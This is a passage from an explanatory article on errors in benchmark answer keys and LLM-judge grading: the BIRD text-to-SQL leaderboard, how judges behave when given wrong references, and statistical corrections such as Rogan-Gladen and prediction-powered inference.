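BIRD is a benchmark for turning English questions into database queries. The scoring program runs a system's query and compares the result with that of a reference query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 100 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They then ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions of the sample.

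The system CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. Systems moved five places on average. Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 systems.

Some of the errors favoured particular systems. The annotators had repeatedly left out DISTINCT, a keyword that stops a query from counting the same thing twice. On two of the affected questions, CHESS was marked wrong for a correct query, while another system, SFT CodeS-15B, was marked right for making the same mistake as the annotators. Correcting those two reference queries moved the gap between the systems by four points in CHESS's favour on a set of 100 questions. After all the corrections, CHESS had gained 19 points and SFT CodeS-15B had lost four.

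Wrong reference answers account for only part of this movement. Jin and colleagues also reworded 19 questions and changed the background information for 17, so the systems were doing partly different tasks. A system built on a language model may also give different answers from one run to the next. And with 100 questions, each is worth a full point, so the rankings are rough.

The difference between the BIRD and ImageNet results is still consistent with the formula. The BIRD systems started close together, nearly half of the questions needed correction, and a practice such as including DISTINCT in queries helped one system and hurt another. The 2021 ImageNet study had few errors, and its models ranged from the early AlexNet to NASNet-large.

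Multiple-choice benchmarks seem to lie in between. *BenchMarker* (2026) ranked ten language models on 12 of them, with and without items that an automatic tool had flagged as badly written. Removing those items moved models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of random items did. Removing items that the models might have seen in training, or could solve by a shortcut, did not change the ranking.

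### The BIRD leaderboard

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many BIRD questions are flawed, in order to judge the leaderboard without correcting every question. Four language models wrote queries for all 1,534 questions. A program combined 44 signals, such as whether the models' results agreed with one another but not with the reference, and flagged 37.2% of the questions in the November 2025 version. The team measured the program's mistakes on 200 questions checked by hand and, after adjusting for them, estimated that 37% of the questions are flawed (95% interval 30% to 43%).

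Audits of BIRD have reported error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because they define an error differently. The 37% figure includes ambiguous questions and inconsistent data, as well as wrong reference queries.

With e at 37%, the worst-case limit allows a gap to move by 74 points. That is no help when the leading systems are only one to three points apart. Zhou and colleagues therefore assumed that each correction is equally likely to help either system, and that corrections are independent of one another. Each can move the gap by up to 2/N, but moves in opposite directions partly cancel. With M flawed questions, the standard deviation of the total is at most

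2√M / N.

With 564 flawed questions out of 1,534, the standard deviation is 3.1 points. A system therefore needs a lead of 1.645 standard deviations, or 5.09 points, before one can be 95% confident that it is really better. The top system on the development set didn't lead any of the next 20 systems by that much.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as a worst-case calculation, but it excludes the most damaging errors, those whose correction favors one system on average. If each correction helped one system by an average of a fifth of a question, the gap would move by 0.2 × 564/1,534, or 7.4 points. Repeated mistakes like the missing DISTINCT can have this effect, because every system that makes the same mistake gets credit for it.

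In another respect the calculation is too pessimistic, because few corrections will move a gap by the full 2/N. Many affect both systems alike. If only a fifth of the corrections moved the gap, each by 1/N, a lead of 1.1 points would be enough. The 5.09-point figure is best read as a rough warning about small leads.

BIRD also has a hidden test set, which offers a partial check. The rankings of the top 30 systems on the two sets had a Kendall's tau of 0.664. The expected value was about 0.41 if the errors reordered closely scored systems as much as the calculation implies and the hidden set had no such errors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that both sets contain the same kinds of error, which would favor the same systems on both. They also allow that their calculation may overstate the noise, in which case some small leads are real. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the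 hidden answers.

### Strong models need better keys

The formula also gives the share of a model's apparent failures that fall on miskeyed items:

e(1 − r) / [(1 − e)(1 − a) + e(1 − r)].

Suppose again that 5% of the items are miskeyed and that models never match a wrong answer. If a model is 60% accurate on the other items, 12% of its apparent failures are on miskeyed items. For a model that is 99% accurate on them, the share is 84%. Miskeyed items make up five percentage points of each model's error rate, but the stronger model has few other failures. An answer key that was good enough when a benchmark was new can therefore become useless for studying the failures that remain as models improve.

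In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked questions from 15 benchmarks that many researchers considered solved, including GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school mathematics problems. They had several leading models answer each question, then inspected every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers, removed badly written questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

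In SVAMP, 30 of the 300 questions examined were faulty, and these accounted for 77% of the models' apparent errors. In GSM8K, 27 of 300 were faulty, and these accounted for 48% of apparent errors. (The paper's introduction gives the proportion of faulty GSM8K questions as 5%, but its detailed count comes to 9%.) In high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, only two of 270 were faulty, and these accounted for 5% of apparent errors.

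These numbers also show that r can be far from zero. The average model had 10.1 apparent errors on GSM8K before the cleanup and 5.2 after it. The 27 faulty questions therefore caused only about five of its errors, so it matched the recorded answer on roughly 80% of those questions. All but one of them were badly written rather than simply miskeyed, and the models probably read many of them as their writers intended. If the models had matched none of the recorded answers, the faulty questions would have caused 84% of the errors instead of 48%.

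The cleanup also exposed real model failures. One problem has 67 classrooms of 66 students and buses with 6 seats, so the school needs exactly 737 buses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, did the division correctly and then rounded up to 738. When Vendrow and colleagues wrote similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. When most apparent failures in a benchmark are label errors, a few real failures are easy to dismiss as label errors too.

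This method checks only failures, so nobody inspects a question if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. It can show that a model is better than its score, but it can't reveal points that the model didn't deserve.

### How many items to check

A random audit can put a limit on e without anyone checking the whole benchmark. If a share e of the items are miskeyed, the chance that n randomly chosen items contain no error is about (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the largest error rate that is still plausible after a clean audit. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the 95% upper limit is close to

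3/n.

If an audit of 100 items finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%, and with 300 items it is probably below 1%. If the auditor finds one error in n items, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The rule assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. In Guo's study, one annotator missed four of 14 labels known to be wrong. If an auditor catches only 71% of errors, an audit that finds none supports a limit of about 4.2/n. The items must also be a random sample, so the rule doesn't apply to the PHYBench review, which covered only failures.

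An audit can put a low upper limit on a benchmark's overall error rate but provide little information about the error rate in each subject. An audit of 300 MMLU questions would cover about five per subject, and finding no errors in those five can't rule out an error rate of 45% in that subject.

The same rule applies to a model's failures. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, made no errors on the 273 cleaned SVAMP questions, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.1% on similar questions.

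Claims that a model almost never fails need the most accurate answer keys. Suppose a model fails on 1% of correctly keyed items and never matches a wrong reference answer. No more than about 0.11% of the items can be miskeyed if nine in ten of its apparent failures are to be genuine. An auditor would have to check about 2,700 randomly sampled items without finding an error to establish that, and many benchmarks don't have that many. It is easier to check every apparent failure, as Vendrow and colleagues did, and add a random sample of the successes to look for answers wrongly marked correct.

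The table below covers only errors in the answer key. The choice of questions adds further uncertainty, often enough to make it unclear which model leads. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 leaderboards and found that in 12 of them, this uncertainty alone left several models sharing the leading tier.

| Conclusion | Accuracy the key needs | A sufficient check |
|---|---|---|
| The score is within 1 point of what a corrected key would give | At most 1% of items miskeyed | No errors in 300 random items |
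| A model that leads by 1 point on this benchmark is really ahead | Less than 0.5% miskeyed, if nothing is known about which errors favour which model | No errors in just over 600 random items, or a check of every item on which the two models' answers differ |
| The model fails only about 1% of the time, and at least nine in ten apparent failures are genuine | At most about 0.11% miskeyed, if the model never matches a wrong answer | A check of every apparent failure and a random sample of successes |

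## What happens when a model grades answers against the reference?

Even with a correct answer key, a grader has to decide whether a model's output agrees with the reference answer. The rope problem went wrong at this step. The simplest method is exact matching, in which a program checks whether the two strings are identical, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This works for multiple-choice letters, but it marks "Sasha and Malia Obama" wrong when the reference is "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama".

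A program can also test whether two answers are equivalent. For formulas, it can subtract one from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero. This test would have matched the two answers to the rope problem. A programmer has to write such a rule for each kind of answer, and a bad rule, like LegalBench's deletion of decimal points, corrupts every answer it changes. But the program applies its rule the same way every time, so an auditor can find the fault and rescore the responses.

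An LLM judge can compare whole sentences without a special rule for each format. Its prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and instructions. In OpenAI's widely used template for its SimpleQA benchmark, the judge marks each candidate as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged answer is correct if it includes the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. Numbers must agree to the last significant figure of the reference, so 115,000 matches "120k" but 113,000 doesn't. The template isn't fully consistent, since one of its examples accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the reference is 1.73.

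*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) compared LLM judges with simpler automatic measures, such as counting the words a response shares with the reference. When the judges had references written by experts, even the weakest judge agreed with human graders more than the best simpler measure did. But unlike these measures, an LLM judge has often learned an answer to the question during training, and that answer may differ from the reference.

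### Thirteen judges with wrong references

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what judge models do when the reference contradicts what they have learned. The study used about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (general knowledge) and SciQ (science), plus 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

For each question, the researchers replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. A random swap used an answer of the same type from another question in the dataset. For a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, for example, the reference changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, in this case the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if all thirteen judges regarded it as wrong.

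Each judge then graded two candidate answers, one true and one that repeated the wrong reference. It graded both against the correct reference and again against the wrong one. The right verdict depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference that the judge received. If that reference is Joyce John II, the judge should accept "Joyce John II won the award" and reject the true answer. Accuracy is

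(share of matching candidates accepted + share of non-matching candidates rejected) / 2.

A judge that rejects everything scores 50%. With wrong references, a judge that ignores the reference and grades by the truth scores 0%.

The table gives the results for random swaps on SciQ, where most of the judges did worst. The last two columns divide the accuracy with wrong references into its two halves. (For Qwen-3-30B-think, the halves average 84.5% rather than 85.2%, a small discrepancy in the paper.)

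| Judge | Accuracy with correct references | Accuracy with wrong references | Accepts an answer that matches the wrong reference | Rejects the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 18.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
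| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 25.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about the same as random guessing, because it rejected most answers of both kinds, much as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. Qwen-2.5-72B made a different mistake, accepting 77% of the true answers even though they contradicted the reference.

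The drops were smaller on the other datasets. With random swaps, GPT-4o lost 37 points on NQ-Open, 33 on FreshQA and 27 on PopQA, compared with 49 on SciQ. Plausible swaps caused smaller drops, with GPT-4o losing 8 to 22 points and no other judge losing more than 20 on any dataset.

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to a conflict between the reference and the judge's own knowledge, and several of their results support this. Judges failed more often when the wrong reference named a famous person than an obscure one. On FreshQA, they failed more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

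But disagreement alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a judge overrule the reference. The team also collected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. On NQ-Open, judges were about equally accurate with either reference. If judges overruled every reference they disagreed with, they should have been less accurate with the original. Some of these conflicts were mild. For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism".

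### Does a more capable judge do better?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as judges become more capable, but their results support this only for increases in model size. On SciQ with random swaps, the drop grew from 42 points for Qwen-2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) to 49 for the 32B version and 58 for the 72B version.

Models trained to reason at length before answering lost far fewer points, so it is hard to call the problem a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points, while its reasoning version, Qwen-3-30B-think, lost 14. On the other three datasets, the ordinary version lost 13 to 29 points and the reasoning version lost 2 to 7. GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, never lost more than 3 points on any dataset with either kind of swap.

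Reasoning barely helped the small model, however. Qwen-3-4B-think still lost 40 points on SciQ, only 4 fewer than the ordinary version. The ordinary version accepted 18% of the answers that matched the wrong reference, while the reasoning version accepted 93%. But the reasoning version also accepted 76% of the true answers that contradicted the reference, up from 9%. The model went from rejecting most answers to accepting most of them, a change that is barely visible in its overall accuracy.

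Asking an ordinary model to reason can make its grading worse. When the prompt told GPT-4o to explain its reasoning before giving a grade, its drop on SciQ with random swaps grew from 49 to 66 points, although its drops on plausible swaps shrank. Lee and colleagues read 50 random-swap cases in which this instruction turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, GPT-4o explicitly put its own knowledge above the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, with Bing Russell as the wrong reference. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, named Shere Khan instead, and failed the candidate answer that matched the reference.

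Other prompt changes did not eliminate the drop. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to grade by the reference and ignore outside knowledge reduced its drop on SciQ to 34 points. Worked examples with swapped references had almost no effect. A grading prompt from an earlier paper raised the drop to 74 points, so a judge's results with one prompt may not hold with another.

### If the answer key is wrong

The experiment counts it as an error when a judge overrules the reference. This is right if the evaluator wants to know whether answers match the reference, for example because a fact has changed since the judge was trained. But when the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it marks a true answer wrong, which makes the score less accurate. A judge that overrules the reference marks the true answer correct, but this also hides the error in the reference. Vendrow and colleagues found bad questions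 by inspecting apparent failures, which wouldn't include a true answer that the judge had accepted.

Real errors in answer keys probably look more like the plausible swaps than the random ones, since few people would write a random swap like Bing Russell in a key and few models would give it as an answer. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o rejected the true answer 94% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5 rejected it 96% to 99% of the time. With either judge, most errors in a real key would therefore affect the models' scores.

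The formula for a benchmark with miskeyed items can include the judge. As before, let e be the share of miskeyed items, c the share of these that the model answers correctly, and r the share on which it repeats the wrong reference answer. If the judge accepts a true answer that contradicts the key at rate u, and an answer that matches the wrong key at rate w, the miskeyed items contribute

e(cu + rw)

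to the model's score, assuming that the judge rejects all other answers to them. A judge that always follows the key has u = 0 and w = 1, which gives er. With a corrected key, these items would contribute ec.

Suppose 5% of the items have a wrong answer in the key, and a model answers 90% of those items correctly and repeats the key's mistake on the other 10%. The model would earn 4.5 percentage points from these items under a corrected key, but only 0.5 from a judge that always follows the wrong key. If the judges performed at their SciQ rates for plausible swaps, it would earn 0.7 points from GPT-5, 0.6 from GPT-4o and 3.2 from Qwen-2.5-72B.

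This doesn't make Qwen-2.5-72B the best judge, because it still accepted 31% of the plausible wrong answers when the reference was correct, while GPT-5 accepted 1%. If the evaluated model gives such answers on a tenth of the correctly keyed items, Qwen-2.5-72B adds about 2.9 unearned points to that model's score. Evaluators can use a trusted set to estimate a judge's error rates and correct the average score, but they still have to decide whether the judge should check for agreement with the key or for truth.

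### When the judge can't answer the question

A judge model can improve on the reference answer only if it has a better one. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well judges grade answers to questions that the judges themselves get wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark that used GPT-4's answers as references for these questions. Fifteen of those references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning, and the team corrected them.

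Six models each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response, and the financial professionals graded the responses to their own questions. Graders saw the reference answer and could look things up, but not with a chatbot. They were told to fail a response if any part of it was wrong.

Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no consensus or settled on "not sure". In the labels released with *No Free Labels*, for example, one GPT-4o response on the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio has one vote for "incorrect" and two for "not sure". The results therefore describe clear cases, and agreement on all 1,200 responses would probably be lower.

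Five of the models also acted as judges. They graded answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person. The table shows how well two of these judges agreed with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means chance agreement).

| Judge | Questions | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Judge answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
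| GPT-4o | Judge answered incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Judge answered correctly | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Judge answered incorrectly | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a human reference, GPT-4o graded hardly better than chance on the questions it couldn't answer. Using its own wrong answer as a reference didn't help, because a response with the same mistake would look correct. With human references, its agreement on these questions rose to 0.81, so it did follow references that contradicted its own answers. These references were correct, and they presumably conflicted less starkly with its answers than randomly swapped references would.

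The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.54 and 0.56 with human references, while GPT-4o never scored above 0.52 without them. The rows split the questions differently for each judge, so they aren't a strict comparison, but Krumdick and colleagues report that the small judge can also score higher on the same set of responses. For an evaluator with a limited budget, better references may help more than a better judge.

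References don't have to come from people, as long as they are correct. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement, averaged over the judges, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with a reference that someone had edited to make it wrong.

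Wrong references caused errors mainly by leading judges to reject correct responses. The judges must still have accepted some correct responses, because their kappa was above 0, which is what a judge that rejected everything would get. In most of the cases where they accepted a correct response, they wrongly claimed that it agreed with the reference. In a few, a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

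Stronger models can answer more questions, so a current judge would probably need less help on this set. But evaluators write new benchmarks to be hard for current models, so a judge is often grading questions it can't answer.

### One acceptable answer or many

A correct reference can also mislead a judge if other answers would be equally good. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what a judge saw while keeping the model and grading instructions the same. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

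One test used short answers from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs a correct answer to each question with an invented one. The other used FRANK, a set of news summaries in which people labeled each sentence as faithful to the article or not. The source was the supporting text for the questions and the full article for the summaries.

| What the judge saw besides the output | Short answers | News summaries |
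|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference only | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source only | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Source and reference | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

The reference helped a great deal with short answers but not at all with summaries. If a question has only one correct answer, a candidate that disagrees with the reference must be wrong. But a summary leaves out most of its article, and two good summaries can leave out different things. If an article reports a fire, an evacuation and an arrest, and the reference summary mentions only the fire and the arrest, an accurate sentence about the evacuation has no support in the reference.

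The judge's mistakes fit this explanation. It wrongly flagged 80% of the faithful sentences when it saw only the summary, 85% when it also saw the reference, and 31% when it saw the article instead. The fall in balanced accuracy from 0.565 to 0.552 could be noise, but there is no sign that the reference helped.

When the judge was given the reference along with the article, it wrongly flagged 70% of the faithful sentences, more than twice as many as with the article alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because a summary is easier to compare with another short text than with a long article, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

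The reference's advantage on short answers is smaller than the gap between 0.919 and 0.645 suggests, because a correct candidate repeats the reference and is easy for the judge to recognize. A fairer comparison is the share of invented answers the judge caught, which was 88% with the reference and 85% with the supporting text.

The baseline of 0.645 was also unusually low. In that condition, the judge saw the question and flagged 54% of the correct answers. When it saw the answer without the question, it flagged only 20%, and balanced accuracy was 0.145 higher. Kumar and colleagues think the question led the judge to produce its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts were also worded differently, so this explanation remains a guess.

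Both results come from a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one dataset for each type of task. The team predicted the summary results in advance, but the short-answer test was exploratory. For the summaries, a second language model matched each of the judge's complaints to a sentence. A stricter method based on quoted text put the conditions in the same order, with 0.562 for reference-only and 0.574 for no-reference.

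For summaries, an evaluator should give the judge the article but not the reference summary. When there is no source to check against, as with a letter of condolence, evaluators often compare each response with one from an anchor model. When a program can compare answers with the reference, it may be safer than any LLM judge. When Kumar and colleagues tested whether a judge's feedback helped a model improve its answers, they scored the revised arithmetic answers with an answer key. A second LLM judge might have shared the first one's mistakes and counted them as improvements.

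## Can a small trusted set correct many untrusted judgments?

An evaluator can correct a judge's average score without knowing which of its verdicts are wrong. The evaluator only needs to know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, which a trusted set can show. People carefully label a small sample of answers, the judge grades the same sample, and the evaluator compares the grades with the labels. The judge then grades thousands more answers on its own.

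### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same formula works for an LLM judge. Let θ be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct. The judge accepts a share q1 of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects a share q0 of the wrong ones (its specificity), so it also accepts 1 − q0 of the wrong ones. Its pass rate p is therefore

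p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers. On the trusted set, it accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity). The model's estimated accuracy is then (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50/0.60, or 83.3%. To check this, take 600 answers, of which 500 are correct. The judge accepts 450 of the correct answers and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, which makes 480 out of 600, or 80%.

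The raw pass rate is too low here, but for a weaker model it would be too high. With these error rates, a 50% accurate model has a pass rate of 60%, and a 90% accurate model has a pass rate of 84%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only at an accuracy of 75%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of accuracy, with 200 trusted labels and 1,000 other verdicts. The corrected score's 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. At all but a few levels of accuracy, intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it.

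Statisticians call the denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, Youden's J. It is the judge's pass rate on correct answers minus its pass rate on wrong ones. The formula divides any error in p by J, so a one-point error becomes 1.7 points for the judge above. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, J is 0.1 and the same error becomes 10 points. Pass rates of 52%, 54% and 56% from that judge give estimates of 70%, 90% and 110%, the last of which is impossible. When J is zero, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so no correction can help.

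### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the share of trusted answers that are correct and uses the judge to adjust for luck in the choice of the sample:

estimate = trusted mean + λ × (judge's mean on all items − judge's mean on trusted items).

In the basic version, the weight λ is 1. Suppose 70% of the trusted answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the trusted answers but only 78% of all answers. The estimate is 0.70 + (0.78 − 0.80) = 0.68. The judge's higher acceptance rate on the trusted answers suggests that they include a slightly larger share of correct answers than the full set does, so the estimate moves down from 0.70.

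If the trusted set is a random sample, the judge's two means are equal on average, however bad the judge is, so the adjustment adds no bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that this is true for any fixed weight.

The tuned version, PPI++, uses the weight that gives the most precise estimate. If every verdict is either right or wrong and the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, the best weight is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of rejected answers that are correct. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, 450 of the 480 accepted answers and 50 of the 120 rejected answers were correct, so the best weight is 0.94 − 0.42 = 0.52. If a judge's verdicts are unrelated to correctness, the best weight is zero, which leaves the trusted mean unchanged.

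*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the variance of each method. The table shows their results for this judge, with 200 randomly chosen trusted answers and unlimited verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | ±5.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | ±5.0 points |
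| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±4.3 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than using the trusted labels alone, because it uses them only to measure the judge's error rates and ignores the direct evidence of how many trusted answers are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derived a formula for when the method beats trusted labels alone. Under that formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both. Even at 90%, the method helps only if the evaluated model's accuracy is between about 17% and 83%.

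The tuned estimate is as precise as one from 291 trusted labels without a judge. But evaluators usually have to estimate the best weight from the same trusted labels, which adds noise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that with few labels, this noise can make PPI++ worse than using the trusted labels alone. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the trusted ones is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. This minimum is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 102.

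### Bias, interval width and coverage

Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 had trusted labels. They varied true accuracy from 10% to 90% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%, and ran each combination 1,000 times. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the raw pass rate was badly biased unless true accuracy was near 50%, where the two kinds of mistake cancel out. Rogan-Gladen also showed considerable bias with 20 trusted labels.

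All the corrected methods gave 90% intervals that contained the true accuracy about 90% of the time or more, but the intervals differed greatly in width. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the basic version. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

The team also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses and choose the better one. They took three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons, which matched Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random 10% of the human votes served as the trusted set. Across 1,000 random splits, the PPI++ intervals contained the true win rate close to the intended 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The basic version's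 intervals were 35 to 44 points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were so wide, at 76 to 96 points, that they always contained the true win rate but hardly narrowed it down. In the Qwen comparison, the interval around either judge's raw pass rate never contained the true win rate.

The judges don't seem to have helped even PPI++ much. With 41 to 49 trusted votes and no judge, the usual formula gives a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were poor at this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. At the low end, the correlation with human votes is also about 0.14, which is close to the break-even point of 0.15 that the rule from *No Free Lunch* gives for 49 labels. (Votes aren't normally distributed, so the rule is only a rough guide here.)

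The Rogan-Gladen correction did better when Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested it on older Chatbot Arena data. They estimated the win rates of six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. Those models differed more in quality, which probably made the better response easier to pick. But on Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B, none of the seven judges they tested made the correction more precise than human votes alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the correction was more precise than human votes alone when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge.

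### Reusing a judge's error rates for another model

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, an evaluator using Rogan-Gladen can measure them once and reuse them, while prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of trusted labels for each new model's answers. This advantage could outweigh Rogan-Gladen's wide intervals.

Suppose an evaluator checks the judge from the first example on a model that is 75% accurate. At that accuracy the judge's mistakes cancel out, so it appears unbiased. The evaluator then uses the judge on a second model, which is 50% accurate, and the judge accepts 60% of the answers. Basic prediction-powered inference with the old trusted set makes no adjustment and returns 60%. Rogan-Gladen returns (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 50%, which is correct. For the same reason, the evaluator can include extra wrong answers in a trusted set for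 Rogan-Gladen to measure specificity more precisely.

But a judge may make different mistakes on different models' answers. It might miss a false claim in a fluent answer but catch it in a clumsy one. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. A judge's error rates can depend on the record of steps it reads, so evaluators can't in general apply rates measured on one agent to another.

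Reusing one model's error rates to correct another model's score can be worse than making no correction. Suppose two models are both 70% accurate, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 70% for model A and 50% for model B. The judge accepts 72% of A's answers and 78% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both scores with A's error rates, the estimated accuracies are 70% for A and 80% for B. The false gap grows from 6 points to 10 because the formula divides it by A's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0.6.

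Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals and Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
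| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate trusted sets | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| PPI++, separate sets, twice the labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models, Rogan-Gladen estimated that Gemma was 33 points behind when it was almost 5 points ahead. PPI++ correctly estimated that Gemma was ahead but overestimated its lead, and its intervals did not contain the true value. Fiedler treats this as a warning about judges with a low J. Another possible explanation is that the trusted set happened to favor Gemma, since the results come from a single split of the questions.

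Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before reusing error rates. This requires trusted labels for both models, so reusing error rates saves less labeling. The check can also miss a problem. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead that it didn't have.

If an evaluator reuses one model's trusted set for another model, the PPI++ estimate is unbiased only when the weight is 1/J. Fiedler shows that PPI++ with this weight is the same as Rogan-Gladen, so it has the same instability.

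### The factor-of-two limit

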